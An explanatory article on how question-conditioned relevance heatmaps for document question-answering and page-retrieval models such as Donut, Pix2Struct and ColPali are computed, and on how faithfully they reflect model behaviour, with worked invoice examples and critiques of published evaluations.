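# Question-conditioned relevance heatmaps for multimodal document models: how they are made and what they show

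## What a question-conditioned heatmap of a document page is

A question-conditioned relevance heatmap is a coloured overlay on the image of a document page. Warm colours mark the parts of the page that a model scores as relevant to a particular question, and a different question about the same page can produce a different pattern. Researchers draw these maps mostly for document question answering, in which a model receives a page image and a question and returns a short text answer. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* that such models typically do not show which regions of the page support their answers. A heatmap can supply this information, depending on how it was computed and whether the model used the coloured regions.

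### The task and its scores

A one-page invoice from a paper supplier might have the supplier's name in a coloured band at the top, a table of goods, and three lines at the bottom right that read "Subtotal 1,150.00", "VAT 230.00" and "Total due 1,380.00". For the question "What is the total amount due?" the correct output is "1,380.00". To produce it, the model has to recognise the characters and also connect the right number with its label, on a page full of other numbers in the same typeface.

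Two datasets recur in the heatmap research. The older, *DocVQA* by Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, contains 50,000 questions on 12,767 page images from an archive of industry documents, most of them dating from 1960 to 2000. Remote workers wrote the questions and copied the answers verbatim from the page. The pages are dense, averaging about 183 words, while the answers average about two. The answer therefore nearly always occupies a small spot on the page, but the dataset does not record where.

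The newer dataset, PFL-DocVQA, consists entirely of invoices. Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assembled 336,842 questions on 117,661 pages from 6,574 suppliers in *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering*. They started from labelled pairs of a field and its value, such as "total" and "1,380.00", used a template to turn each field into a question, and used a language model to vary the wording. The questions are more uniform than DocVQA's, and the same suppliers appear repeatedly.

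Accuracy, the simpler of the two answer scores, is the share of questions for which the output matches an accepted answer exactly. An output of "1,330.00" for our invoice scores nothing. Mathew and colleagues thought this too harsh on small reading errors and made average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) their main score. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, a dataset of questions about text in photographs, had introduced it; *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) defines the score of an output $o$ against an accepted answer $a$ as

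$$s(a,o)=\begin{cases}1-NL(a,o) & \text{if } NL(a,o)<0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $NL$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. If a question has several accepted answers, the best match counts, and ANLS is the average over all questions. The cut-off is 0.5 on the assumption that an output with half its characters wrong is probably different text, not a misreading. *InfographicVQA* (2021) uses the same definition for infographics and adds that both strings are converted to lower case first.

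If a model reads "1,380.00" as "1,330.00", one of the eight characters is wrong and the score is 0.875. If it also answers a second question exactly right and gives an unrelated word for a third, its ANLS over the three questions is (0.875 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.625, and its accuracy is one third. Human volunteers had 94.36% accuracy and an ANLS of 0.981 on the DocVQA test questions, so most of their wrong answers were close to the correct ones.

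This leniency can be misleading on invoices. A model that reads every character correctly but wrongly selects the subtotal, "1,150.00", has only two characters wrong and scores 0.75. The error is one of location, which a heatmap should reveal, but ANLS penalizes it only slightly. When the answers are amounts, accuracy is therefore useful alongside ANLS.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If the printed total fills a box of 20 by 5 mm, and a model predicts a box of 40 by 10 mm that contains it, the shared area is 100 square millimetres, the total area is 400, and the IoU is 0.25. The score is low because the predicted box is too large, even though it contains the whole true box. Indrehus and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of the true box that lies inside the predicted one, which is 1 in this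 example.

### From page to patches

Document models differ in whether they rely on optical character recognition (OCR), the machine reading of printed text, and *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification* (2026) still classifies them this way. In an OCR-dependent system, one program finds the text on the page, another turns it into characters, and the answering model works from the resulting words and their positions. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer*, objected that this is slow and that errors carry forward. If the OCR program reads "1,380.00" as "1,880.00", the answering model may be unable to recover the correct number.

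An OCR-free model takes in pixels and outputs text. Its encoder divides the page image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The encoder's layers then mix information between patches, so the final embedding for the patch over "1,380.00" can also encode that "Total due" is to its left. A patch can therefore score high on a heatmap because of content elsewhere on the page.

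A decoder then writes the answer piece by piece from the embeddings. Much of the heatmap work builds on two OCR-free models, which take in the question at different points.

Kim and colleagues' model, Donut, gives the question to the decoder as the start of the text it must continue. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the patch embeddings of our invoice are the same whether someone asks for the total or the supplier, and the question can affect which patches matter only in the decoder.

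*Pix2Struct* (Lee, Joshi et al., 2022) draws the question as a header on the page image, above the document, and the encoder processes both together. The embeddings therefore depend on the question from the start. The question also occupies its own patches, so a map of the whole input can colour the question as well as the page.

Because of this difference, when Souibgui, Choi and colleagues (2025) moved their *DocVXQA* heatmap method from Pix2Struct to Donut, they had to feed the encoded question separately into the component that produces the map. Large general-purpose vision-language models have long been more accurate than either model on DocVQA, where Donut has an ANLS of 0.675 and the larger Pix2Struct 0.766. But Donut and Pix2Struct are small and open, which makes it feasible to inspect and retrain them.

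### Scores into colours

The smallest area a heatmap can colour is one patch, and patches are large. *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the page retriever ColPali as reducing each page to 448 by 448 pixels and dividing it into a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 patches. On an A4 page, which measures 210 by 297 mm, each patch covers about 6.6 by 9.3 mm, roughly three or four digits wide and two lines of ordinary text high. "VAT 230.00" and "Total due 1,380.00" can easily fall in the same row of patches, in which case a heatmap on this grid cannot show which of the two lines is relevant.

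Pix2Struct keeps the page's proportions and fits in as many fixed-size patches as a set limit allows. Indrehus and colleagues use 512 patches, each about 11 mm square on an A4 sheet, ignoring the header. The full Pix2Struct model they compare with their own uses 4,096, each about 4 mm square. Some of the apparent imprecision in published heatmaps comes from the size of these patches.

The remaining steps are similar across methods. Each patch gets one relevance score, and software rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. For example, if the lowest raw score on the page is 2 and the highest is 10, a patch with a score of 8 becomes (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the page, usually by interpolating between neighbouring patches, and overlays it on the page in semi-transparent colour, often from blue for low to red for high. Rescaling can mislead because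 the top patch gets the hottest colour even if nothing on the page fits the question. Interpolation can also mislead because it adds smooth contours that aren't in the original grid.

The same scores can also serve as a mask. One picks a threshold, say 0.5, and blanks out every patch that scores below it. The pixel ratio is the share of the page that stays visible.

### Where the scores come from

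Two heatmaps that look alike can be evidence about different things, because their scores may come from different models or from different stages of the same model.

Some heatmaps come from a separate retriever, a model that finds pages but doesn't write answers. *ColPali* (2024) describes one that searches a collection for the page that best fits a question. It compares each piece of the question with every patch of a page, then scores the page by summing the best match for each piece. These similarities can be laid over the page as a heatmap. The heatmap can explain why the retriever ranked an invoice highly without showing how a second model got "1,380.00" from it.

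A post-hoc map comes from the answering model after training, without changing the model. It can use attention weights, which govern how much each patch contributes as the decoder writes; gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if the values at a patch shifted slightly; or changes in the output when parts of the page are covered. Kim and colleagues overlaid Donut's attention on an unseen page and found that it fell on the appropriate text, but recommended it only as an "auxiliary indicator". That caution was sensible because, although these methods use the model that gave the answer, the numbers they produce may not match what determined it. Indrehus and colleagues stress that such methods come with no guarantee.

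In a self-explainable model, the map is a step on the way to the answer, so it affects the output by construction. DocVXQA, the model of Souibgui and colleagues, produces a mask and then answers from the masked page. CoExVQA, the model of Indrehus and colleagues, goes from a heatmap to a box around the answer, and from the box to the text. How much the map affects the output, and whether it captures everything that matters, still have to be tested. As Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Both models also learn their heatmaps partly by imitating those of ColPali, a retriever, so a map from either may look sensible partly because of ColPali.

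### Faithful, plausible, or both

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, two qualities of an explanation that people tend to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. A heatmap is faithful to the degree that the regions it highlights are those the model used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, so a plausible heatmap highlights what a reader would expect.

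A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a second question about the invoice is "Who is the provider of this document?", and the model, having seen hundreds of invoices from this supplier in training, produces the name from memory, prompted by the coloured band and the layout of the table. A map that highlights the printed name would be plausible but unfaithful, because the model didn't rely on that text. A faithful map would highlight the empty end of the band and the ruled lines of the table, and leave the name dark. Most readers would find this map implausible and take it for a malfunction, although it would correctly warn them that the model hadn't relied on the printed name.

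A model can occasionally answer from memory instead of from the page. Tito and colleagues removed every clue to the supplier's name from both the image and the OCR text of invoices, then asked a model trained on invoices for the name. It was right 3.55% of the time for suppliers that had appeared in its training data and 0.17% of the time for suppliers that had not. Before training on the invoices, the same model never got one right. The test does not show what the model relies on when the name is there to read.

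Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing whether a heatmap is faithful, because people cannot tell by looking at it. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These heatmaps would help users make better decisions even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

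One can test a map by editing the page. The highlighted regions are sufficient if the model still gives its answer when it receives only those regions. They are necessary if the model no longer gives that answer when they are removed, a property Jacovi and Goldberg call comprehensiveness. Suppose a map of our invoice highlights the "Total due" line. The line is sufficient if the model still answers "1,380.00" when the rest of the page is blank, and necessary if removing the line makes the model stop giving that answer.

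Both tests can mislead. A map that highlights the entire page passes both, which is why the pixel ratio matters. A map that highlights only the digits "1,380.00" may pass the sufficiency test just because, as Souibgui and colleagues warn, a model given a lone number tends to return it, with or without evidence that it is the total. The necessity test can reject an accurate map when the page contains the same information twice. If the invoice has a payment slip at the foot with the amount printed again, blanking out the "Total due" line may not change the answer, even if the model had been using that line. Blanking out part of a page also creates an unusual input, which might contribute more to a lost answer than the missing text does.

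Jacovi and Goldberg trace a deeper difficulty to an assumption behind heatmaps in general, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This is false on the invoice, where the words "Total due" identify which of the many numbers is the total, but are useless without that number. A heatmap can colour both, but it can't show that they count only as a pair. Partly for reasons like this, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful, and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even for a single page.

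## Similarity maps from the ColPali page retriever

A ColPali heatmap shows the comparisons between the question and the page's patches that the retriever uses to compute the page's score, so its values don't have to be estimated afterwards. The map is still harder to read correctly than it looks, mostly because of what a patch's embedding contains.

### Late interaction, step by step

Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced late interaction in 2020 for a text retriever called ColBERT, and Manuel Faysse and colleagues applied it to page images in *ColPali*. The interaction is called "late" because the model encodes the question and the page separately and compares them only at the end. A search engine can therefore encode its whole collection in advance and reuse those encodings for every question.

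A vision encoder first turns the page's 1,024 patches into embeddings. A language model then processes these together, so that each one can include information from all the other patches, and a final layer reduces each embedding to a vector of 128 numbers. ColPali also feeds in the same instruction with every page, "Describe the image", and keeps the vectors for its six tokens (words or pieces of words). A stored page is therefore 1,030 vectors, of which 1,024 correspond to a place on the page.

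The same language model produces one vector of 128 numbers for each token in the question. It also processes five filler tokens, which represent no text but can become useful through training.

All these vectors have length 1. Multiplying two of them number by number and adding up the products therefore gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With $q_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th question token and $v_j$ for the $j$-th page vector, the similarities form a matrix

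$$s_{ij}=\langle q_i, v_j\rangle$$

with one row per token and one column per page vector. The page score takes the best match in each row and adds these up:

$$S=\sum_i \max_j s_{ij}$$

Take three tokens from "What is the total amount due?" and four patches of the paper supplier's invoice, with invented similarities:

| | Supplier's name | Table heading "Amount" | "Total due 1,380.00" | Blank margin |
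|---|---|---|---|---|
| total | 0.10 | 0.30 | **0.80** | 0.20 |
| amount | 0.15 | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| due | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.65** |

The page score is 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.65 = 2.15. The other nine similarities have no effect on it. The token "due" matches the printed total quite well, at 0.60, but this similarity is not added to the score because the token matches the blank margin slightly better.

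A match on a blank margin may look like a fault, but nothing in ColPali's training discourages it. The training data consist of 118,695 questions, each paired with a whole page. For each question, the loss compares the score $s^+$ of the right page with the score $s^-$ of the highest-scoring wrong page in the same batch:

$$\log\left(1+\exp(s^- - s^+)\right)$$

ColPali's training loss falls as the correct page's score rises relative to the scores of other pages. The training data doesn't label where on the page the evidence is, so any match that raises the correct page's score lowers the loss, wherever on the page it occurs.

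Patch-by-patch matching greatly improves retrieval. Faysse and colleagues measure it with nDCG@5, a ranking score that is 100 when the right page always comes first and falls as that page slips down the top five. On ViDoRe, the benchmark they released with the model, ColPali averages 81.3, while a version that averages all the patches into one vector per page scores 58.8. Passing the patches through the language model matters even more, since late interaction applied directly to the original vision encoder's patch embeddings scored 2.5. Not every vision model can therefore produce a usable similarity map, because its patch vectors may not be comparable with words at all.

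### One token's map and the merged map

The map for a single token is one row of the matrix, laid over the page. The map for "total" has one bright patch, at the printed total. The map for "due" has two bright patches, and the brighter one is on a blank part of the page.

People often want one picture per question, and the usual way to get it is to take the maximum down each column:

$$M_j=\max_i s_{ij}$$

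This gives the four patches values of 0.15, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.65, which become 0, 0.85, 1 and 0.77 after rescaling to between 0 and 1. The margin now looks almost as relevant as the table heading, and the reader cannot see that the single word "due" is responsible.

The merged map also takes the best token for each patch, whereas the page score takes the best patch for each token, so a patch's brightness can differ from its importance to the score. Removing the margin's vector lowers the page score by only 0.05, because "due" still matches the printed total at 0.60. Removing the printed total's vector lowers the score by 0.50. The merged map shows the margin at 0.65 and the printed total at 0.80, which barely reflects this tenfold difference.

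Another weakness is that the plain maximum treats all words alike, so "what" or "the" can colour a patch as strongly as "total". *ViSAR* (Mialland, Plantevit and colleagues, 2026) takes the same column-wise maximum but first multiplies the similarities by weights intended to play down words that have a match on every page. It then subtracts the average over all patches and sets negative values to zero, so only above-average patches remain.

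Their purpose was to decide how many pages to send to an answering model, so their evidence concerns page ranking, not the look of the map. On MMLongBench, a set of questions about long documents, ColPali with all the weights placed 76.4% of the evidence pages in its top five. Without the token weights the figure was 75.0%, and without both the token weights and a second set for whole pages it was 66.1%. Treating all words alike did little harm to the ranking when that was the only change. It may do more harm to a heatmap, where one stray word can light up a patch.

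### The maps in the ColPali paper

Faysse and colleagues discuss two maps, each for one word of a question. The first question asks at which hour of the day electricity generation was highest in 2019, and the page contains a chart of generation by hour. The map for "hour" is bright on the printed words "hourly" and "hours", and they take this as a sign that ColPali can read. It is also bright along the horizontal axis, where the hours are marked. The match with the axis is more interesting because an ordinary word search for "hour" would not find an axis by what it measures.

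The second question, in French, asks what part of Kazakhstan's oil production comes from offshore fields. The map for "Kazakhstan" is bright wherever that word appears on the page, and also around "Kashagan", the name of an offshore oil field in the country. Faysse and colleagues suggest that the model is using knowledge of the world. This is plausible, but the match could also come from spelling, since the two names begin and end with the same letters, or from the text around the patch, since a page about Kazakh oil probably mentions the field close to the country.

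Both maps also have a few bright patches on blank parts of the page, which the paper offers an explanation for, discussed below. It describes the maps as "interpretable insights into model focus zones". The two chosen examples show that ColPali can match a word to its printed form or to something related in meaning, but not how often it does so.

### Which matches the ranking depends on

In *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction*, Qiao, Ju and colleagues (2025) examined the matches more systematically. They first retrained ColPali and confirmed the advantage of late interaction, which scored 27.1 points higher than the version with one vector per page. They then divided the question-side tokens into the words of the question and the special tokens (the filler tokens and any fixed prompt text). For each group, they measured how well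 the pages were still ranked when only that group's matches counted towards the page score.

They ran this on four datasets with ColPali and with ColQwen2, a successor that uses the same scoring on a different vision-language model. The results, in nDCG@5, were as follows:

| Pages | ColPali: all tokens | Question words only | Special tokens only | ColQwen2: all tokens | Question words only | Special tokens only |
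|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 94.0 | 94.3 | 85.5 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 91.1 |
| Scientific figures | 82.2 | 81.9 | 59.7 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 63.5 |
| Environmental reports (French) | 76.0 | 75.4 | 50.6 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 59.2 |
| Tables (French) | 84.1 | 84.4 | 72.6 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 75.4 |

With the question words alone, ColPali lost 0.1% of its score on average and ColQwen2 lost 0.7%. With the special tokens alone, they lost 20.9% and 19.9%. The question words are therefore enough to produce nearly the same ranking, which supports drawing maps from them and ignoring the special tokens.

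The special tokens don't stand for anything in the question, and Qiao and colleagues observe that they often match white background on page images. Yet ColPali still scores 85.5 on the healthcare pages when it uses only these tokens. The special tokens must therefore have absorbed some of the question's meaning in the language model, and the patches they match must hold information about what the page is about. If a good share of those patches are blank, then blank patches carry information about the page. Qiao and colleagues don't report how large the share is, so this evidence is only suggestive.

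For the question words, they traced the matches of one query, "What services does Health Team Works provide?", on one page. "Services" and "does" both matched a patch containing "service", and "works" matched a patch containing "works". "Health" and "team" each matched the patch above the one with the printed word. "Provide" matched two patches, one with the letters "ctices" and one of white background. They saw similar patterns in ColPali and concluded that words tend to match patches containing the same or a similar word, or patches next to them.

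That conclusion seems right to me for the example, but it rests on a case study, because image patches have no word lists for checking matches automatically. Qiao and colleagues could count matches only when they gave the retrievers machine-read text instead of page images. In those tests, ColQwen2 lost 39.9% of its score on the text-heavy environmental reports when only exact word matches counted, and 85.1% when only the other matches counted. On scientific figures, which contain few words, the pattern reversed, with losses of 66.5% and 32.7%. If page images behave similarly, a map for a chart should contain more matches by meaning than a map for a page of prose, and be harder to check by eye.

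### Why the bright patch may be next to the word, or on blank paper

A patch's vector describes more than the pixels under it, because the model's layers mix information between patches. Liu, Hu and colleagues (*Structural Anchor Pruning*, 2026) studied this layer by layer in the retrievers ColPali, ColQwen2 and Jina v4. They propose that patches gather information from one another through much of the network, with some acting as hubs, and that the last few layers then reshape the result to fit possible questions.

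To find the hubs, they added up how much attention each patch received from all the others in the layers just before that final reshaping. They kept the top tenth of the patches, without using any question. With only those patches, the three retrievers retained 93–96% of their nDCG@5 on the first version of ViDoRe and 88–90% on a harder second version. Even when they chose patches at random, keeping at least half retained roughly 95% or more of the score. Much of the information a retriever uses is evidently repeated across many patches.

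Other measurements are consistent with this. *Generative Late-Interaction Embeddings For Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) finds that the vectors of a ColPali page, which have 128 numbers each, lie close to a surface of only five or six dimensions. When Faysse and colleagues merged similar patch vectors until a third were left, ColPali kept 97.8% of its performance, although the loss was greater on the densest pages.

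This redundancy probably explains many of the near misses. If the patch with "health" and the patch above it have similar vectors, a tiny difference can easily give the patch without the word the higher score. A word may also straddle the border between two patches. In either case, a bright patch beside the evidence doesn't indicate that the retriever found the wrong thing, so it makes sense to treat the surrounding patches as part of the match.

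*Beyond Bag-of-Patches* (2026) adds one vector to each page to capture the overall layout, which suggests that patch vectors don't convey the whole page well, even with context. The extra vector is trained using textual descriptions, and each token's best match can be either this vector or a patch. A match with the extra vector is another that a heatmap can't show, because a vector for the whole page has no location.

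Bright patches on blank paper need a different explanation, since no nearby word accounts for them. Faysse and colleagues point to a 2023 finding by Timothée Darcet and colleagues that vision transformers, the type of network used in ColPali's vision encoder, repurpose some patches for internal computation. These patches store information about the whole image instead of the spot they cover. Darcet and colleagues called the extra tokens that can take over this job "registers". If ColPali also uses patches this way, a white patch might match "Kazakhstan" because it stores a summary of a page about Kazakhstan.

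The idea fits what Qiao and colleagues saw with the special tokens. It also fits *Bifocal* (2026), a method for discarding image patches in general-purpose multimodal models, which relies on the observation that patches with unusually long vectors mostly lie on background. Such long vectors are typical of register-like patches. But Faysse and colleagues present the idea as a belief and didn't test it. It is also hard to check from the finished map, because ColPali scales all its vectors to length 1, which removes the difference in length.

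A rough check is to redraw the map for an unrelated question. If the same blank patch is bright for "total", "supplier" and "delivery address", its brightness has little to do with any one of them. If it is bright for only one, the register explanation is less convincing but still possible.

### Newer retrievers and a more cautious reading

ColPali is no longer near the top. Lac and Wu (2026) report in *NeoMME* that on the third version of ViDoRe, scored from 0 to 1, ColPali gets 0.430 and its successor ColQwen2.5 gets 0.524. Their own model, NeoMME, gets 0.556 with about a quarter of ColPali's parameters. Newer models still use late interaction. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) keeps the same sum of maxima, and NeoMME differs only in dividing the sum by the number of question tokens, which doesn't change the maps. The resolution has improved. NeoMME can process a page up to 2,048 pixels long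 in patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a patch on an A4 sheet can be as small as 4.6 mm square. At that size, "VAT 230.00" and "Total due 1,380.00" would usually fall in different rows of patches.

Lac and Wu's map for the same question about electricity generation looks much like ColPali's. For the word "hour", it is bright around the chart title, the axis label and the numbered hours. Tony Wu also co-wrote the earlier ColPali paper, but he and Lac are more careful about what such a map means. They call it "a qualitative diagnostic, not a complete explanation of the retrieval score", because the background may contain register-like patches and some positions that enter the score can't be drawn.

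NeoMME illustrates the second reason. A page of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in all, but NeoMME stores 4,162 vectors for it. The other 66 belong to markers: one for the start of the input, one for the start of the image, and one for the end of each row. Suppose that "due" in the invoice example matched an end-of-row marker at 0.70. The marker would then supply that token's share of the score, but the map for "due" would still show the blank margin as the brightest spot, even though the margin had contributed nothing. ColPali has the same problem on a smaller scale with the six tokens of its instruction.

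Changing what the retriever stores can make matches easier to interpret. ColParse, the method in *Beyond the Grid* (2026), divides a page into layout components and stores vectors for these instead of for grid cells, so each match can be traced to a named part of the page, such as a table. The paper presents this as a gain in interpretability, and many readers will find "this table" more useful than a patch of colour near the table. However, the explanation can be no finer than the components, and a mistake in dividing up the page carries over into every match.

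### A map of the score, for the retriever only

The map for one token is faithful in a way that few other heatmaps are, because the value at the token's best-matching patch is exactly what the token adds to the page score. This faithfulness covers only the last step of the calculation, not the pixels, since the vector at the bright patch may encode text from elsewhere on the page. To find out which pixels mattered, one would have to change them and encode the page again.

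A single map also doesn't show why one page ranks above another. Suppose the collection holds twelve monthly invoices from the same supplier, and someone asks for the total due in March. The word "total" will match the "Total due" line at about 0.80 on all twelve, so this bright patch doesn't help rank the March invoice first. The difference has to come from "March", whose patch may be no brighter than the others. Seeing this would require comparing the map with that of the second-ranked page.

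The page score doesn't test whether the bright patches fall on the evidence, although *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* already uses such maps to select regions.

The largest gap is between the retriever and the model that answers the question, because that model never receives the patch similarities. Mialland and colleagues used ColPali to pick five pages for each question in LongDocURL, another set of questions about long documents, and passed the same pages to five answering models. Qwen3-VL answered 64.6% of the questions correctly, Qwen2.5-VL 59.3%, InternVL3.5 58.7%, Idefics3 40.8% and LLaVA-OV 26.4%. The ColPali map for a given question and page is the same for all five models, so it can't explain why one answered correctly and another did not.

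Mialland and colleagues also used their weighted patch scores to measure how strongly the material relevant to a question was concentrated on a few pages. With all three retrievers they tried, Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly more often when this material was more concentrated. A scattered pattern may therefore be a sign that an answer is less reliable. But questions with a single, clearly printed answer are likely to produce both a concentrated pattern and a correct answer, so the correlation gives no reason to think that the answering model used the patches that ColPali matched. The same caution applies to DocVXQA and CoExVQA, which use ColPali's maps as a question prior, meaning a training target for their own heatmaps.

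## Similarity maps tested against marked evidence regions

Checking whether a retriever's bright patches fall on the evidence requires comparing them with evidence regions marked by hand. *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (Athos Georgiou, December 2025) makes this comparison using 1,619 questions about scientific papers. It tests three newer retrievers of ColPali's type, none of them trained to locate evidence within a page.

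The questions come from BBox-DocVQA, a dataset now called SciEGQA. In *SciEGQA*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) explain that annotators first boxed every self-contained unit in 80 papers, such as a paragraph, a figure with its caption, or a table with its title and notes. Experts then wrote questions and picked the boxes needed to answer them. Because the boxes were drawn first, annotators could not fit them to the questions, but the boxes are often much larger than the answer. If a question is about one table cell, the evidence is the whole table. About 46% of the questions need one box, 34% need several on one page, and 20% need boxes on different pages.

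### From patch scores to text regions

Georgiou starts from the merged map, in which each patch $j$ has the value $M_j$, its best similarity with any question token. An OCR program divides the page into regions such as paragraphs and tables, and gives the coordinates of each. A region $r$ with box $B_r$ then gets a weighted average of the patch scores:

$$\mathrm{rel}(q,r)=\frac{\sum_j \mathrm{IoU}(B_r,b_j)\,M_j}{\sum_j \mathrm{IoU}(B_r,b_j)}$$

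Here $b_j$ is the square that patch $j$ covers. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps large regions from scoring high just because they cover many patches.

Suppose the "Total due" line on our invoice lies entirely within a row of patches that score 0.80. The "VAT" line above it is 42 pixels wide and 8 high. Its top 7 pixels lie in a row of patches that score 0.40, and its bottom pixel lies in the 0.80 row below. The VAT line overlaps three patches in each row, with an IoU of 0.226 for each upper patch and 0.027 for each lower one. Its score is therefore (0.226 × 0.40 + 0.027 × 0.80) / (0.226 + 0.027) = 0.44, well below the 0.80 of "Total due".

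The published results, however, use a simpler rule that gives each region the highest score among the patches it touches. Under this rule the VAT line also gets 0.80, because of that single row of pixels. A threshold at the 50th percentile then removes low-scoring material.

### Results by model and field

The hit rates below are the share of questions for which the IoU with the marked evidence reached the given level.

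| Retriever | Parameters | Mean IoU | IoU ≥ 0.25 | IoU ≥ 0.5 | IoU ≥ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColModernVBERT | 250 million | 0.480 | 72.2% | 45.5% | 27.9% |
| ColQwen3-4B | 4 billion | 0.569 | 84.4% | 59.7% | 35.8% |
| ColQwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.569 | 83.9% | 59.8% | 36.1% |

Georgiou estimates that a region picked at random would reach 0.5 about 6.7% of the time. Results vary greatly by field. ColQwen3-4B reached 0.5 on 78.1% of questions in electrical engineering and 75.5% in computer science, but on only 46.7% in economics and 28.7% in mathematics, where the smallest model did almost as well, at 27.1%. Increasing the parameters from 4 to 8 billion made practically no difference overall, which suggests that something other than the retriever limited the scores.

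### How much patch size limits the map

One of Georgiou's suggested causes is patch size. A heatmap colours whole patches, so a small region usually brings some of its surroundings with it. For a region of $w$ by $h$ pixels and patches $s$ pixels wide, the paper gives an upper limit on the share of the coloured area that belongs to the region:

$$\frac{w\,h}{(w+s)(h+s)}$$

ColPali's patches are 14 pixels wide, so the formula gives 73% for a 200-by-50-pixel paragraph and 46% for a 50-by-20-pixel label.

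These figures are useful, but they are not upper limits. A region of 56 by 28 pixels that starts at the corner of a patch fills eight patches, so its share is 100%, while the formula gives a maximum of 53%. The proof is wrong because it calculates the area the patches cover when the region is badly aligned, which does not limit the share in the best case.

The expression does describe the average. A region that can start anywhere relative to the grid touches patches that span $w+s$ pixels across and $h+s$ pixels down on average. The small label touches four or five patches across and two or three down, so its share ranges from 34% to 64% depending on where it falls. The paragraph's share ranges from 64% to 85%.

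Patch size does not directly cap the scores in this test, because the boxes that Georgiou compares with the annotators' boxes come from the OCR program, and their edges don't follow the patch grid. Coarse patches can make the map favour a neighbouring region over the right one, but if it favours the right one, the IoU depends only on how the OCR program drew the box.

The rule that Yu and colleagues' annotators follow for equations is a more likely reason for the poor result in mathematics. They draw one box around an equation and the text needed to identify its variables, but an OCR program may well separate the two. If a marked box covers three OCR regions of equal size, none can have an IoU above one third, and the question counts as a failure whichever region the map scores highest.

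### Which failures belong to the map

Georgiou's error analysis partly supports this explanation. Georgiou attributes 414 of ColQwen3-4B's 487 failures (85%) to the OCR program, which had produced no region with an IoU of 0.5 or more. In the other 73 cases, a suitable region existed but the method selected a different one.

But the paper also reports that the top-ranked region failed for 652 questions. For 487 of these, no selected region was good enough. For the other 165, a suitable region was selected but ranked below a worse one, which the OCR program can't have caused. If these 165 cases count as errors of the map, its share of the failures rises from 15% to 37% (238 of 652).

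Some of the 165 may come from the hottest-patch rule rather than the patch scores, since two neighbouring regions that share a hot patch can tie, as the VAT and "Total due" lines do. The most favourable result for the map in the same counts comes from the 1,205 questions for which the OCR program produced a suitable region. The top-ranked region was good enough for 967 of them, or 80%.

### What a map that ignored the question would score

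That 80% figure assumes that the hit rate refers to the top-ranked region, as the paper states, but a smaller experiment casts doubt on this. Georgiou tried twelve settings on 80 questions, ten from each field. With the threshold at the 25th percentile, which admits nearly all regions, 68.8% of questions reached an IoU of 0.5. At the 75th percentile, four of the six settings gave the same result and the other two did slightly worse.

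If only the top-ranked region counts, this is unsurprising, because a lenient threshold just keeps more regions further down the list. But with the lenient threshold, switching from the hottest-patch rule to a weighted average didn't change the results either. A different ranking rule should have changed the top-ranked region on at least a few of the 80 pages. The identical figures suggest that the evaluation counted a good match anywhere among the admitted regions. If so, the 68.8% measures how well the OCR boxes fit the annotators' boxes, and the map contributed nothing to it.

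Georgiou calculated the 6.7% random baseline as one divided by an assumed 15 regions per page, rather than measuring it. This baseline is a reasonable comparison if the method gets one guess. If every admitted region counts, the fair comparison is a random filter that keeps as much OCR text as the ColQwen3-4B filter did, which was 71%. Such a random filter would retain a suitable region about 71% of the time when there was one, or for roughly 53% of all questions. The 59.7% result is a small improvement on that.

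Neither baseline shows whether the map depends on the question. A rule that always picked the largest region might do well, because the marked evidence consists of whole paragraphs, figures and tables, never page numbers or running headers. A stricter control would redraw each map using a different question about the same paper. If the hit rate barely fell, the bright patches would mark what is prominent on the page rather than what is relevant to the question.

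Georgiou observes that 72% of the variation in IoU is between questions about the same document, and attributes this to how well each question suits the model. But different questions also have different evidence boxes, so even a method that ignored the question would overlap some boxes and miss others.

### Comparisons without OCR regions

*RegionRAG* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler comparison that needs neither an OCR program nor a threshold. It compared the average similarity between question and patches inside marked boxes with the average over the whole page. For the retriever ColQwen2.5, the averages on DocVQA were 0.112 inside the boxes and 0.062 over the whole page. On infographics they were 0.138 and 0.109. Similarity was therefore higher over the evidence, although some of the difference may arise because the boxes contain print while the page average includes blank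 margins.

Li and colleagues then trained their own retriever, RegionRAG. Part of its training used 98,000 examples with marked boxes and pulled each question's vector towards the vectors of the patches inside its box. On DocVQA, its average similarity was 0.271 inside the boxes and 0.119 overall. The ratio of the two rose from 1.8 to 2.3, so maps can be sharper than ordinary retriever training makes them.

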